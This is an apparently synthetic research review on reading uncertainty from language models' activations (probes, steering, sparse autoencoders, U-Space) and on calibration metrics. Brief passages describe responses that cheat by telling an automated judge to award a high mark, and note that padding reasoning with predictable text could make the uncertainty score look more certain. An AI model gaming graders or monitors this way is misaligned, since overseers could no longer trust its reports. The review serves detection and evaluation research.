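# Whether language models that represent uncertainty internally can be made calibrated and transparent in what they say

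## The proposal, and what calibration and internal representation mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so a reader who cannot check the facts has little to go on except how sure the model sounds. Calibration researchers measure whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to things a person would recognise, including uncertainty. The proposal is to combine these efforts by finding where a model represents uncertainty, then building models whose words reflect it.

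*Mapping Clinical Doubt* (Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh, November 2025) expresses this hope. It compares the internal activity of small language models on paired prompts, one using a firm word such as "must" and the other a tentative word such as "might". It concludes that such findings open a way to models that are "not only more interpretable, but also more epistemically aware". On any ordinary reading, an epistemically aware model is one whose claims about the limits of its knowledge are true. But the paper's limitations section leaves to future work how internal signals of uncertainty relate to the confidence a model expresses and to its calibration. The paper thus acknowledges that its proposal goes beyond its experiment, and it is not obvious how much follows merely from a model encoding a distinction.

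### Three things that go by the name of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can mean several things, and one medical question is enough to show the differences. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Given the same instructions, a language model may answer G12C on one run and G12D on the next.

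Linguistic uncertainty is hedging in a text the model reads or writes. Suppose a clinician pastes a note above the question, and the note states that Sotorasib "may target" KRAS G12C. Changing "may target" to "targets" removes the linguistic uncertainty, but the model may well answer correctly either way, since both versions contain the answer. The activity inside the model would probably differ between the two notes, because any system that handles English competently has to treat "may" differently from a flat assertion. That difference comes from the note's wording and need not have anything to do with the model's own reliability.

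Uncertainty can also appear as spread in the token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer can have a low probability because the model splits probability between different answers, such as G12C and G12D, or between several wordings of the same answer, such as "KRAS G12C", "the G12C mutant of KRAS" and "KRAS with the G12C mutation". *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) argues that token probabilities represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so if a claim has many paraphrases, each may have a low probability however certain the claim is. One way around this problem is to ask the question many times and group the answers by meaning. This gives answer consistency, the degree to which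 the answers concentrate on one option.

The clinician wants the chance that the answer is right, which is different from both of these. If the model's training text repeated an error about Sotorasib often enough, the model might answer G12D every time. Its token probabilities would be sharply peaked and its answers perfectly consistent, but they would always be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations* explicitly excludes such cases. Its method addresses arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and not errors a model makes consistently because its training data were bad.

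A further distinction, which applies across these senses, is where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of a fair coin, for which no extra training data would improve on a forecast of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The Sotorasib question has a settled answer, so any doubt about it is epistemic, and looking up the drug would resolve it. Standard calibration measures do not separate the two sources.

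### Activations, probes and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The network turns each token of the text into a long vector of numbers, and each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream, and its value after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next token. All the numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations. In this report, an internal signal is any quantity that one can read from the activations and that varies with some kind of uncertainty. The definition deliberately leaves open which kind.

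A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To probe for correctness, they collect the activation vector *h* for each of a few thousand answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that a logistic function of *w·h + b* predicts the label. They then test the probe on answers it has not seen. Lin and colleagues did a version of this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They trained a linear probe to predict whether an arithmetic answer was correct from the vector that OpenAI's interface returned for the question and answer. The probe also worked to some extent on kinds of problems it had not been trained on. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. It does not show that the model uses that information, because the probe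 is separate from the model and is fitted to labels that the researchers supplied.

Steering tests whether a model uses an internal representation. Researchers take a direction *v* in activation space, often the difference between the average activations in two contrasting sets of cases. They add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, and see how the output changes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Adding a high-confidence vector at the token just after the answer raised the model's stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence vector there lowered it. The same intervention one token later had no effect. This is evidence that something at the token just after the answer influences stated confidence, but it is not yet evidence about correctness,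 because a vector that made the model sound surer of everything, true or false, would produce the same result.

### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

A model is calibrated if, at each confidence level *p* it uses, a fraction *p* of its answers are right. For example, 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right.

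The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 42 of the first group and 24 of the second right. Accuracy in the upper bin is therefore 0.70, which is 0.20 below the confidence, while accuracy in the lower bin is 0.60, which matches the confidence. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

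Suppose another model gives a confidence of 0.66 for every answer and is right 66 times in 100. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is a perfect 0. But its confidence doesn't help the reader tell the 66 right answers from the 34 wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem and therefore reports a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

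Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A constant confidence of 0.66 produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. The first model has 66 × 34 = 2,244 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them and 1,140 are ties, so the AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55, which means this model also barely discriminates.

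The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the reported confidence is *p*, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. As *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions, the score decomposes into calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are overall). For the first model, the calibration penalty is 0.024, resolution subtracts 0.0024 and uncertainty adds 0.2244, which gives a score of 0.246.

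The table sets the two models beside two others that are also right 66 times in 100.

| Confidence given, and answers right at that confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers (42 right), 0.6 on 40 (24 right) | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 on all 100 (66 right) | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on 60 answers (42 right), 0.6 on 40 (24 right) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 on 60 answers (54 right), 0.3 on 40 (12 right) | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 |

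The model that uses 0.7 and 0.6 is the original model with every 0.9 replaced by 0.7. Anyone with a record of past answers can make that change without looking at the model's activations. It removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because renaming the levels does not change which answers sit at which level. Reaching the last line of the table requires further information about which particular answers are right. An internal signal is attractive mainly because it might carry that information. Since renaming the levels is enough to remove the calibration error, a low ECE by itself is poor evidence that anyone has used an internal signal.

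Lin and colleagues included a constant forecaster as a baseline when they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. On a test set of multiplication and division problems, the constant had a calibration error of 8.5 points, against 19.0 for the trained model. The constant did well there because GPT-3's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the training problems. On another test set, where accuracy was much higher, the constant's error rose to 31.1 points, against 16.4 for the trained model. Calibration is therefore a property of a model on a particular set of questions, and it can be lost when the questions change.

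ECE figures from different papers may also not be directly comparable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify, and that estimates of it are statistically biased. Some papers use ten bins of equal width and others use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, which can give different figures for the same model.

None of these measures tests whether a model's stated confidence reflects its internal state, a property called faithfulness. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) breaks a response into assertions and calls the response faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. In the paper's example, a response states flatly that Barack Obama is a politician but hedges his year of birth, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure".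 The response is faithful if the model is correspondingly less confident in the year. A fuller definition would also require the wording to depend on the internal signal, so that changing the signal changes the words. A model can be faithful or calibrated without being both. The model that always answers G12D and says it is certain may be reporting its internal state accurately, while Lin and colleagues observe that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, whatever its own internal state.

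### What the early work found, and what has changed

Two papers from 2022 shaped most later research. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied two quantities in models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. To measure one of them, P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, showed it its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 0.5.

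P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it will answer correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, calculated the fraction that were right, and trained the model, with an added output, to predict that fraction from the question alone. On held-out trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. It did worse on new tasks. On LAMBADA, where the model must complete a passage from a story, the trivia-trained P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. When training also included LAMBADA and other tasks, the AUROC rose to 0.853 and the Brier score fell to 0.108. The model could therefore learn to predict its accuracy on LAMBADA, but training on trivia alone did not teach it to predict its accuracy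 in general.

Kadavath and colleagues also considered whether P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different data and looked at the questions that only one of the two got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions only it could answer and 0.408 to those only model B could answer. Model B gave 0.477 to the questions only it could answer and 0.409 to those only model A could. P(IK) therefore does reflect something specific to the model, but the differences are only six or seven percentage points, and most of what P(IK) tracks could still be general difficulty.

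Both quantities are numbers that researchers extract from a model and the user never sees. Lin and colleagues instead trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with the model's own answer and a target confidence, and then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, with 0.104 against 0.155. They present this as the first demonstration that a model can express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language, and the claim seems fair with their own qualification, "moderately".

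It is harder to say what the model had learned. The target confidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem, so "10 × 10 = 100" could be assigned low confidence merely because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Training on such a target teaches the model how hard each type of problem is. In a separate comparison, a simple regression on surface features (the operator, the number of digits, the number format) almost matched the trained model's Brier score on the questions with several answers, 0.297 against 0.290, but was clearly worse on multiplication and division, 0.177 against 0.127. The paper rightly presents this, together with its linear probe, as tentative evidence that GPT-3 drew on representations it already had.

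Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied plain next-token predictors, and cautioned that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer, would not be as well calibrated. In their own quick test, one such model looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened its probabilities largely fixed this. The models people now talk to have all been through similar training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude from research published since then that this training damages calibration even as it improves accuracy. They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures in any. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

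Later work also suggests that neither stated confidence nor token probability is always more reliable. Among the studies that Yang and colleagues review, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF models can state confidence scores that are more reliable than their token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models such as GPT-4 was too high and hard to correct with any single prompting method. Zhou and colleagues found that expressions of certainty in the prompt lowered accuracy, and suspected that models' expressions of confidence mimic the language of their training text. On medical examination questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports better Brier scores for token probability than for stated confidence in every model, though the difference for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against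 0.10).

Stated confidence reflects more than token probability and noise. Kumaran and colleagues found that the activations they had located in Gemma explain a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. A model can also deny knowing something it knows. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it did not know the answer when "Do you know the answer?" preceded the same question.

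Cases like the lignite one suggest that a model may hold the information it needs for calibrated confidence but fail to use it in its answers, a problem this report calls readout failure. This possibility makes the proposal of Sridhar and colleagues look promising. If readout failure is common, finding the signal and connecting it to the output would be a sensible programme. But the programme rests on several claims that should be stated explicitly.

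1. The model's activations encode a distinction that has to do with uncertainty.
2. The distinction concerns the chance that the model's own answer is right.
3. The signal can reach the output and govern the confidence the model states.
4. The confidence so stated deserves trust, on the questions people go on to ask.

Sridhar and colleagues offer evidence that models encode hedges in their input. This does not show that models encode whether their own answers are correct, since a model's activations could separate "may target" from "targets" perfectly without containing any trace of its own errors. A probe that does pick out the right answers may be detecting how difficult the questions are in general, a concern that Kadavath and colleagues could only partly dispel. Even a signal specific to the model may have no effect on what it writes. If the signal does affect the model's stated confidence,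 that confidence may still be unreliable. It could follow the signal closely on trivia but fail on LAMBADA, as P(IK) did, or it could faithfully follow a signal that is itself wrong about Sotorasib.

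## Finding where a model represents uncertainty

Researchers have three main ways to locate an internal signal of uncertainty. The first is to run the model on two prompts that differ in only one respect and compare the activations. This doesn't require knowing which answers are right, but any other difference between the prompts will also affect the comparison. The second is to train a probe, which requires labelled examples. The third is to build a direction from vocabulary, which requires neither pairs nor labels. Researchers start from words such as "unclear" and "doubtful" and work backwards through the network to find the activity that makes the model more likely to produce them. They can also look for the signal at different scales, from the whole activation vector to a single neuron.

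### Contrasting "must" with "might"

Sridhar and colleagues built 3,114 pairs of prompts. They took sentences containing words such as "should" and "must" from a collection of persuasive claims published by Anthropic, and blanked out the word. One of the originals reads "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security." Each prompt in its pair gives the sentence with the gap and two replacements to choose from, A) must and B) might, then ends with one of the two letters, as though the model had already begun its reply. The prompt ending in A counts as certain and the one ending in B as uncertain.

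They ran the pairs through Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, open models with between 0.3 and 1.1 billion parameters. At every layer they recorded the residual stream at the last token and computed a quantity they call Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty, or MSU:

MSU(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ ‖h_i(ℓ, certain) − h_i(ℓ, uncertain)‖

Here *h_i(ℓ, ·)* is the activation vector at layer ℓ for one version of pair *i*, *N* is the number of pairs, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. MSU is the average distance between the two activation vectors of a pair. In the 16-layer Llama model, it rose from 2.67 at the first layer to 31.96 at the last, and it also rose with depth in the Qwen models. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that deeper layers progressively encode and amplify uncertainty.

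I don't think this conclusion follows. The reasons below come from analysing the published design, not from a new experiment.

The main problem is that the measured distance may come from the answer letters rather than from certainty. The two prompts in a pair both contain "must" and "might" and differ only in their last letter, A or B. The distance is measured at that letter, so it would be above zero even in a model that had never learned what "might" means. In later layers, the model may well use the letter to retrieve the word it stands for, so some of the distance may reflect certainty. But options such as "red" and "blue" would also produce a distance, and the paper reports no control pairs of this kind. The firm word is option A in every example the paper prints. If that holds throughout, the separate clusters in the plotted activations could simply be As and Bs. Swapping the options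 in half the prompts would help by allowing comparisons between prompts that end in the same letter but select different words.

MSU is also not adjusted for the length of the vectors. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the vectors often get longer with depth, and the distances between them grow too. Suppose the typical vector has length 10 at the first layer and 120 at the last (these lengths are invented). The relative distance would then be 2.67 / 10 = 0.27 at the first layer and 31.96 / 120 = 0.27 at the last. MSU would have risen twelvefold even though the two versions were proportionally no further apart. The same problem affects the paper's claim that Qwen1.5 is the most sensitive of the three models, which rests on its average MSU of 17.0, against 11.5 and 9.4 for the others.

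A large average distance also does not imply that the pairs differ in a common direction. If one pair differs by (3, 4) and another by (−3, −4), each distance is 5 and so is their average, but the average difference is zero. Reading uncertainty from a model requires a direction that means the same thing across prompts, and MSU can't show whether one exists.

The abstract describes a dataset of clinical statements, but the dataset section describes sentences from the persuasion corpus, and the printed examples are about online privacy and social media. The results are therefore not evidence about medical text. The experiment also does not isolate the distinction between "must" and "might" or show where it arises, though these models very probably make that distinction.

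### Probing for what a model could know

What a probe finds depends on its labels. Most probes for uncertainty are trained on right and wrong answers, and it is hard to tell what they track. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a different label, meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In the paper's example, a model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks a fact (epistemic), whereas "Vänern is" has many good continuations (aleatoric).

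Nobody has the true probabilities for ordinary text, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. They looked for tokens where a small model's next-token probabilities had high entropy. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the larger model's entropy was low at the same place, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If the larger model's entropy was also high, they treated the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric. They then trained probes to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

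The small model's entropy already predicts the larger model's, so a probe could succeed just by recovering the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on narrow bands of that entropy and balanced the classes so that the preceding token carried no information about the class. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the large one, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the small model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, neither of which it had seen in training. Scores were lower with the smaller Pythia models, at 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

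These figures come from an easier version of the task, which leaves out the tokens where the larger model is only moderately sure. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The label also records whether the larger model is confident, not whether it is right, so a falsehood the larger model has learned would count as knowable, and no probe can correct this.

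The same researchers tried to draw the distinction without any training. They put one of the small model's own guesses into the prompt as though it came from another document, then checked whether the model copied it. They expected the model to copy the guess when it lacked a fact and to ignore it when the continuation was truly open. The test reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on the LLaMA models but was close to chance on Pythia. The approach is still appealing because it takes the signal from the model's own behavior rather than from a separately trained classifier.

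### Features and neurons

A probe usually combines thousands of activation values, and the result can be hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find more meaningful units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

x ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero coefficients *a_j*. Researchers hope that each direction *d_j*, called a feature, will then correspond to one recognisable thing.

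Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used ready-made autoencoders to look for features that distinguish entities a model knows about from those it doesn't. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities, then ranked the features by how well they separated the two groups in their worst category. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers. One of them is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

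Unlike Sridhar and colleagues, they also tested whether these features affect what the model does. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, which declined some of them for lack of information. When they added the "unknown" feature to the residual stream, the model declined nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write in that direction, refusals became much rarer. Steering with the "known" feature changed the refusal rate less, but it could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The added vectors were around twice the length of the residual stream vector, and a push that big might disrupt a model whatever its direction, which is why their comparison with ten random features at the same strength matters. The effects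 were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also traced part of how the "unknown" feature affects recall. When a model recalls a fact about an entity, certain attention heads (components that move information between token positions) retrieve it from the position of the entity's name. The "unknown" feature makes these heads attend less to the name, so they retrieve less information about the entity.

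Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a given entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it did not know, and adding the "known" feature made it only slightly more likely to answer "yes". A signal that strongly affects whether a model refuses can therefore have little effect on how it answers questions about its own knowledge.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong when the model does not refuse. They read the activations of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model just before it answered. The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The same feature is active on web text in sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." Of the results here, this one comes closest to supporting the hope of Sridhar and colleagues,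 because a feature that responds to unknowns described in a text also responds before the model's own errors. However, all the questions were about entities, and obscure entities are hard for any model, so the feature may be detecting obscurity. Ferrando and colleagues caution that their findings may be specific to recalling facts.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies individual neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, that make the next-token probabilities flatter or sharper while hardly changing which token is most likely.

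An entropy neuron changes the model's confidence indirectly. Just before the model scores the possible tokens, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. The neuron writes into directions that have almost no effect on the scores themselves. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this. Writing there makes the residual stream vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the parts that do determine the scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The standard conversion to probabilities (exponentiate each score and divide by the total) gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the rescaling halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which leaves the tokens in the same order but makes the model less confident.

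To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured how much the quality of the predictions changed, then repeated this with the rescaling frozen. Freezing the rescaling removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several model families, up to LLaMA 2 7B. They also describe token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. Moving towards those frequencies is a reasonable fallback when a model has little other information.

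A case study of entropy neurons uses repeated text, where models tend to become very confident because they can copy earlier text. When GPT-2 Small processed a 100-token passage twice, several entropy neurons changed their activity the second time. Preventing one neuron's activity from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large penalties when the model is confidently wrong.

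Models have neurons that regulate confidence, but only in the sense of token probability. A model could always claim to be certain even if these neurons worked perfectly. Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and prediction error, not what the models said about how sure they were.

### Building directions from words

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) start from vocabulary. They want a signal that is readable from a single answer, needs no labelled examples, and gives some indication of which of four kinds of uncertainty is present: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence or general uncertainty.

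The starting words are 61 from a published list of uncertainty cues and 348 from a published list of words rated for how certain they sound. A separate language model sorts them into the four kinds by meaning. For conflicting evidence, for example, the uncertain words include "contradictory" and "inconclusive", and the certain words include "conclusive" and "substantiated".

The next step is to find what these words correspond to in the middle of the network. At the last layer this is easy, because each token has a direction of its own, and the model scores the token by how far the residual stream points that way. At an earlier layer the later layers have yet to transform the vector, so the same direction may mean something else. Braun and colleagues use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how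 a small change in each number at the earlier layer would change each number at the last layer. It differs from one text to another, so the J-lens averages it over ordinary passages and over the current and later token positions. If *J* is this average and *w* is the direction of a word at the last layer, then the direction of the word at the earlier layer is

g = Jᵀw

On average, and to a first approximation, a small push along *g* raises the word's score more than an equal push in any other direction. Estimating *J* takes some computation but no labels. For one model that had no published lens, 100 passages were enough.

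For each kind of uncertainty, Braun and colleagues average the directions of the uncertain words, average those of the certain words and subtract the second average from the first. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share. The four resulting directions overlap, so they replace them with four perpendicular ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. If the columns of *B* are the original directions, the new ones are the columns of

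U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

The space they span is the U-Space.

One method measures a model's uncertainty along four directions, each representing a different kind of doubt. It takes the residual stream vector two-thirds of the way through the network, at the marker between the model's reasoning and its answer, and computes how far the vector points along each direction. It rescales the four results so that the vector they form has length 2, then applies the function log(1 + eˣ) to each, which squeezes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The uncertainty signal is the length of the resulting vector. Four readings of +1 give 2.63 and four of −1 give 0.63, while a single reading of 2 with the rest at zero gives 2.44. Doubt of any one kind is therefore enough for a high value, and certainty of another kind cannot cancel it.

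The rescaling also discards how strongly the vector points into the U-Space, so the value reflects the balance between doubt and certainty rather than the amount of either. A state with only a small component along the four directions can get the same value as one that lies mostly along them.

The uncertainty score is this value multiplied by the mean entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole reasoning. A high score should mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

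The four kinds of uncertainty come from a word list and might not correspond to anything in the model, so Braun and colleagues tested them with paired inputs. In one pair, a ledger gives an opening balance of 4,200 pounds, while the audited statement gives 3,900 in one version and 4,200 in the other. Both versions ask for the closing balance, and neither contains a word such as "uncertain" or "conflicting". They wrote twelve pairs for each kind, averaged the differences in the activations of Qwen3.5 27B, and used the J-lens to see which words best matched the average direction. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" and "contentious" ranked second and fourth among 248,320 tokens. The best match for each of the four directions was between 1.5 and 2 times as close as the best match for random directions, which matched meaningless fragments.

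This is much better evidence that a model represents a kind of uncertainty, because the pairs differ in the facts and there is a control. The evidence for the division into four categories is weaker. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence have pairwise cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 (1 would mean identical directions), and the one for incompleteness mostly favours words for inability, such as "cannot". I would not rely much on the category name when the readout labels a token as ambiguous or incomplete.

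### How well the U-Space score ranks answers

Braun and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, three open models that reason at length before answering. They took 1,000 questions from each of four sets, which covered professional and graduate-level subjects, olympiad mathematics and trivia. They give AUROC in percentage points, so chance is 50.

The score averaged 71.1. Counting the tokens in a response, and treating longer responses as less reliable, averaged 68.6. Models tend to write more when they are going wrong. Depending on the question set, the median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one. Many elaborate measures of uncertainty did no better than the token count. Semantic entropy, which requires ten extra answers per question, reached 67.8.

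To find out how much each measure adds beyond length, they sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Measure | Average over models, all lengths together | Gemma 4, similar lengths | Qwen3.5, similar lengths | Magistral, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens written | 68.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
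| Mean entropy alone | 67.3 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| U-Space reading alone | 71.0 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| U-Space reading × mean entropy | 71.1 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |

Among responses of similar length, the token count is nearly useless, while the combined score loses only 1.8 points on average. The combined score beats the strongest competing method in the main comparison by 2.2 points on Gemma, 1.9 on Qwen and 4.7 on Magistral. Adding the internal reading to mean entropy improves the result by 2 to 6 points on every model, so the residual stream contains information about correctness that neither length nor entropy captures.

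The score may be less useful in practice, because a user deciding which answers to check can also use length, which is easy to measure. When all lengths are pooled, the score beats the token count by only 2.5 points on average, and on Magistral the token count is better, at 67.8 against 65.7. The U-Space reading without the entropy reaches 68.5 on Magistral, higher than both.

Braun and colleagues tested whether the score might just be responding to words of doubt in the reasoning. Counting those words directly did much worse than the score. The score also did as well on the 77% of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained none of them as it did on the full set. In another test, they took 24 easy questions, kept Gemma's answers fixed and padded the reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, …"). The U-Space reading changed modestly and then levelled off, but the mean entropy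 fell towards the low entropy of the counting. A model that pads its reasoning with predictable text could therefore look more certain on the combined score without being more reliable.

Linear probes trained and tuned on 512 labelled responses from the same question set averaged 81.0 on Gemma, 79.2 on Qwen and 75.4 on Magistral with all lengths combined, compared with 73.2, 74.3 and 65.7 for the U-Space score. The activations evidently contain a good deal more information about correctness than U-Space's four directions extract. But when Braun and colleagues tested the probes on other question sets, the averages fell to 64.9, 65.9 and 61.6, below U-Space on all three models. A probe is the better choice for someone with labelled answers to the kind of question they care about, and the case for U-Space is strongest when there are no such labels.

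A direction can rank responses well without representing what its name suggests, as a side experiment in the same paper illustrates. Braun and colleagues adapted their method to detect responses that cheat, for instance by telling an automated judge to award a high mark. The resulting direction separated cheating from honest responses with an AUROC above 90, even for types of cheating they had left out when building it. But the words it corresponded to were "joke", "bizarre" and "fake", and it did worst on cheats that read like normal text, such as plausible invented citations. They conclude that it was detecting absurdity rather than an intention to cheat. A direction built from words for doubt could similarly predict errors because it responds to something that often accompanies them, such as a strange question.

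Steering might show whether the model uses these directions. Braun and colleagues tried it only on Qwen3.5, adding one direction at a time across a band of middle and later layers, either while the model read the question or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. In the examples they show, the model becomes hesitant even about simple questions. These are individual examples at increasing steering strengths, whereas Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals over 100 questions. The test is also somewhat circular, because the method selects directions that make words of doubt more likely, so pushing harder along them should produce doubtful text. This doesn't show that the model's own hedges come from the same directions. Removing the directions and checking whether the model stops hedging on answers it would otherwise have doubted could test this.

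The score is not calibrated either. Braun and colleagues describe the readout as "not a calibrated safety detector" and evaluate only how well it ranks answers. Converting scores into probabilities would require a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so the method would lose part of the advantage of needing no labels.

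## Testing what the internal signal is about

A probe that ranks right answers above wrong ones may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness. A question's wording often shows that it is hard, and models make more mistakes on hard questions. They also make fewer mistakes about famous people than about obscure ones, and are right more often when they give the same answer every time. A probe could rely on any of these patterns and still reach a good AUROC, as a simple token count nearly did in the comparisons by Braun and colleagues. It would then fail on a question that looks easy but has a catch, a mistaken fact about a famous person, or an error the model repeats every time.

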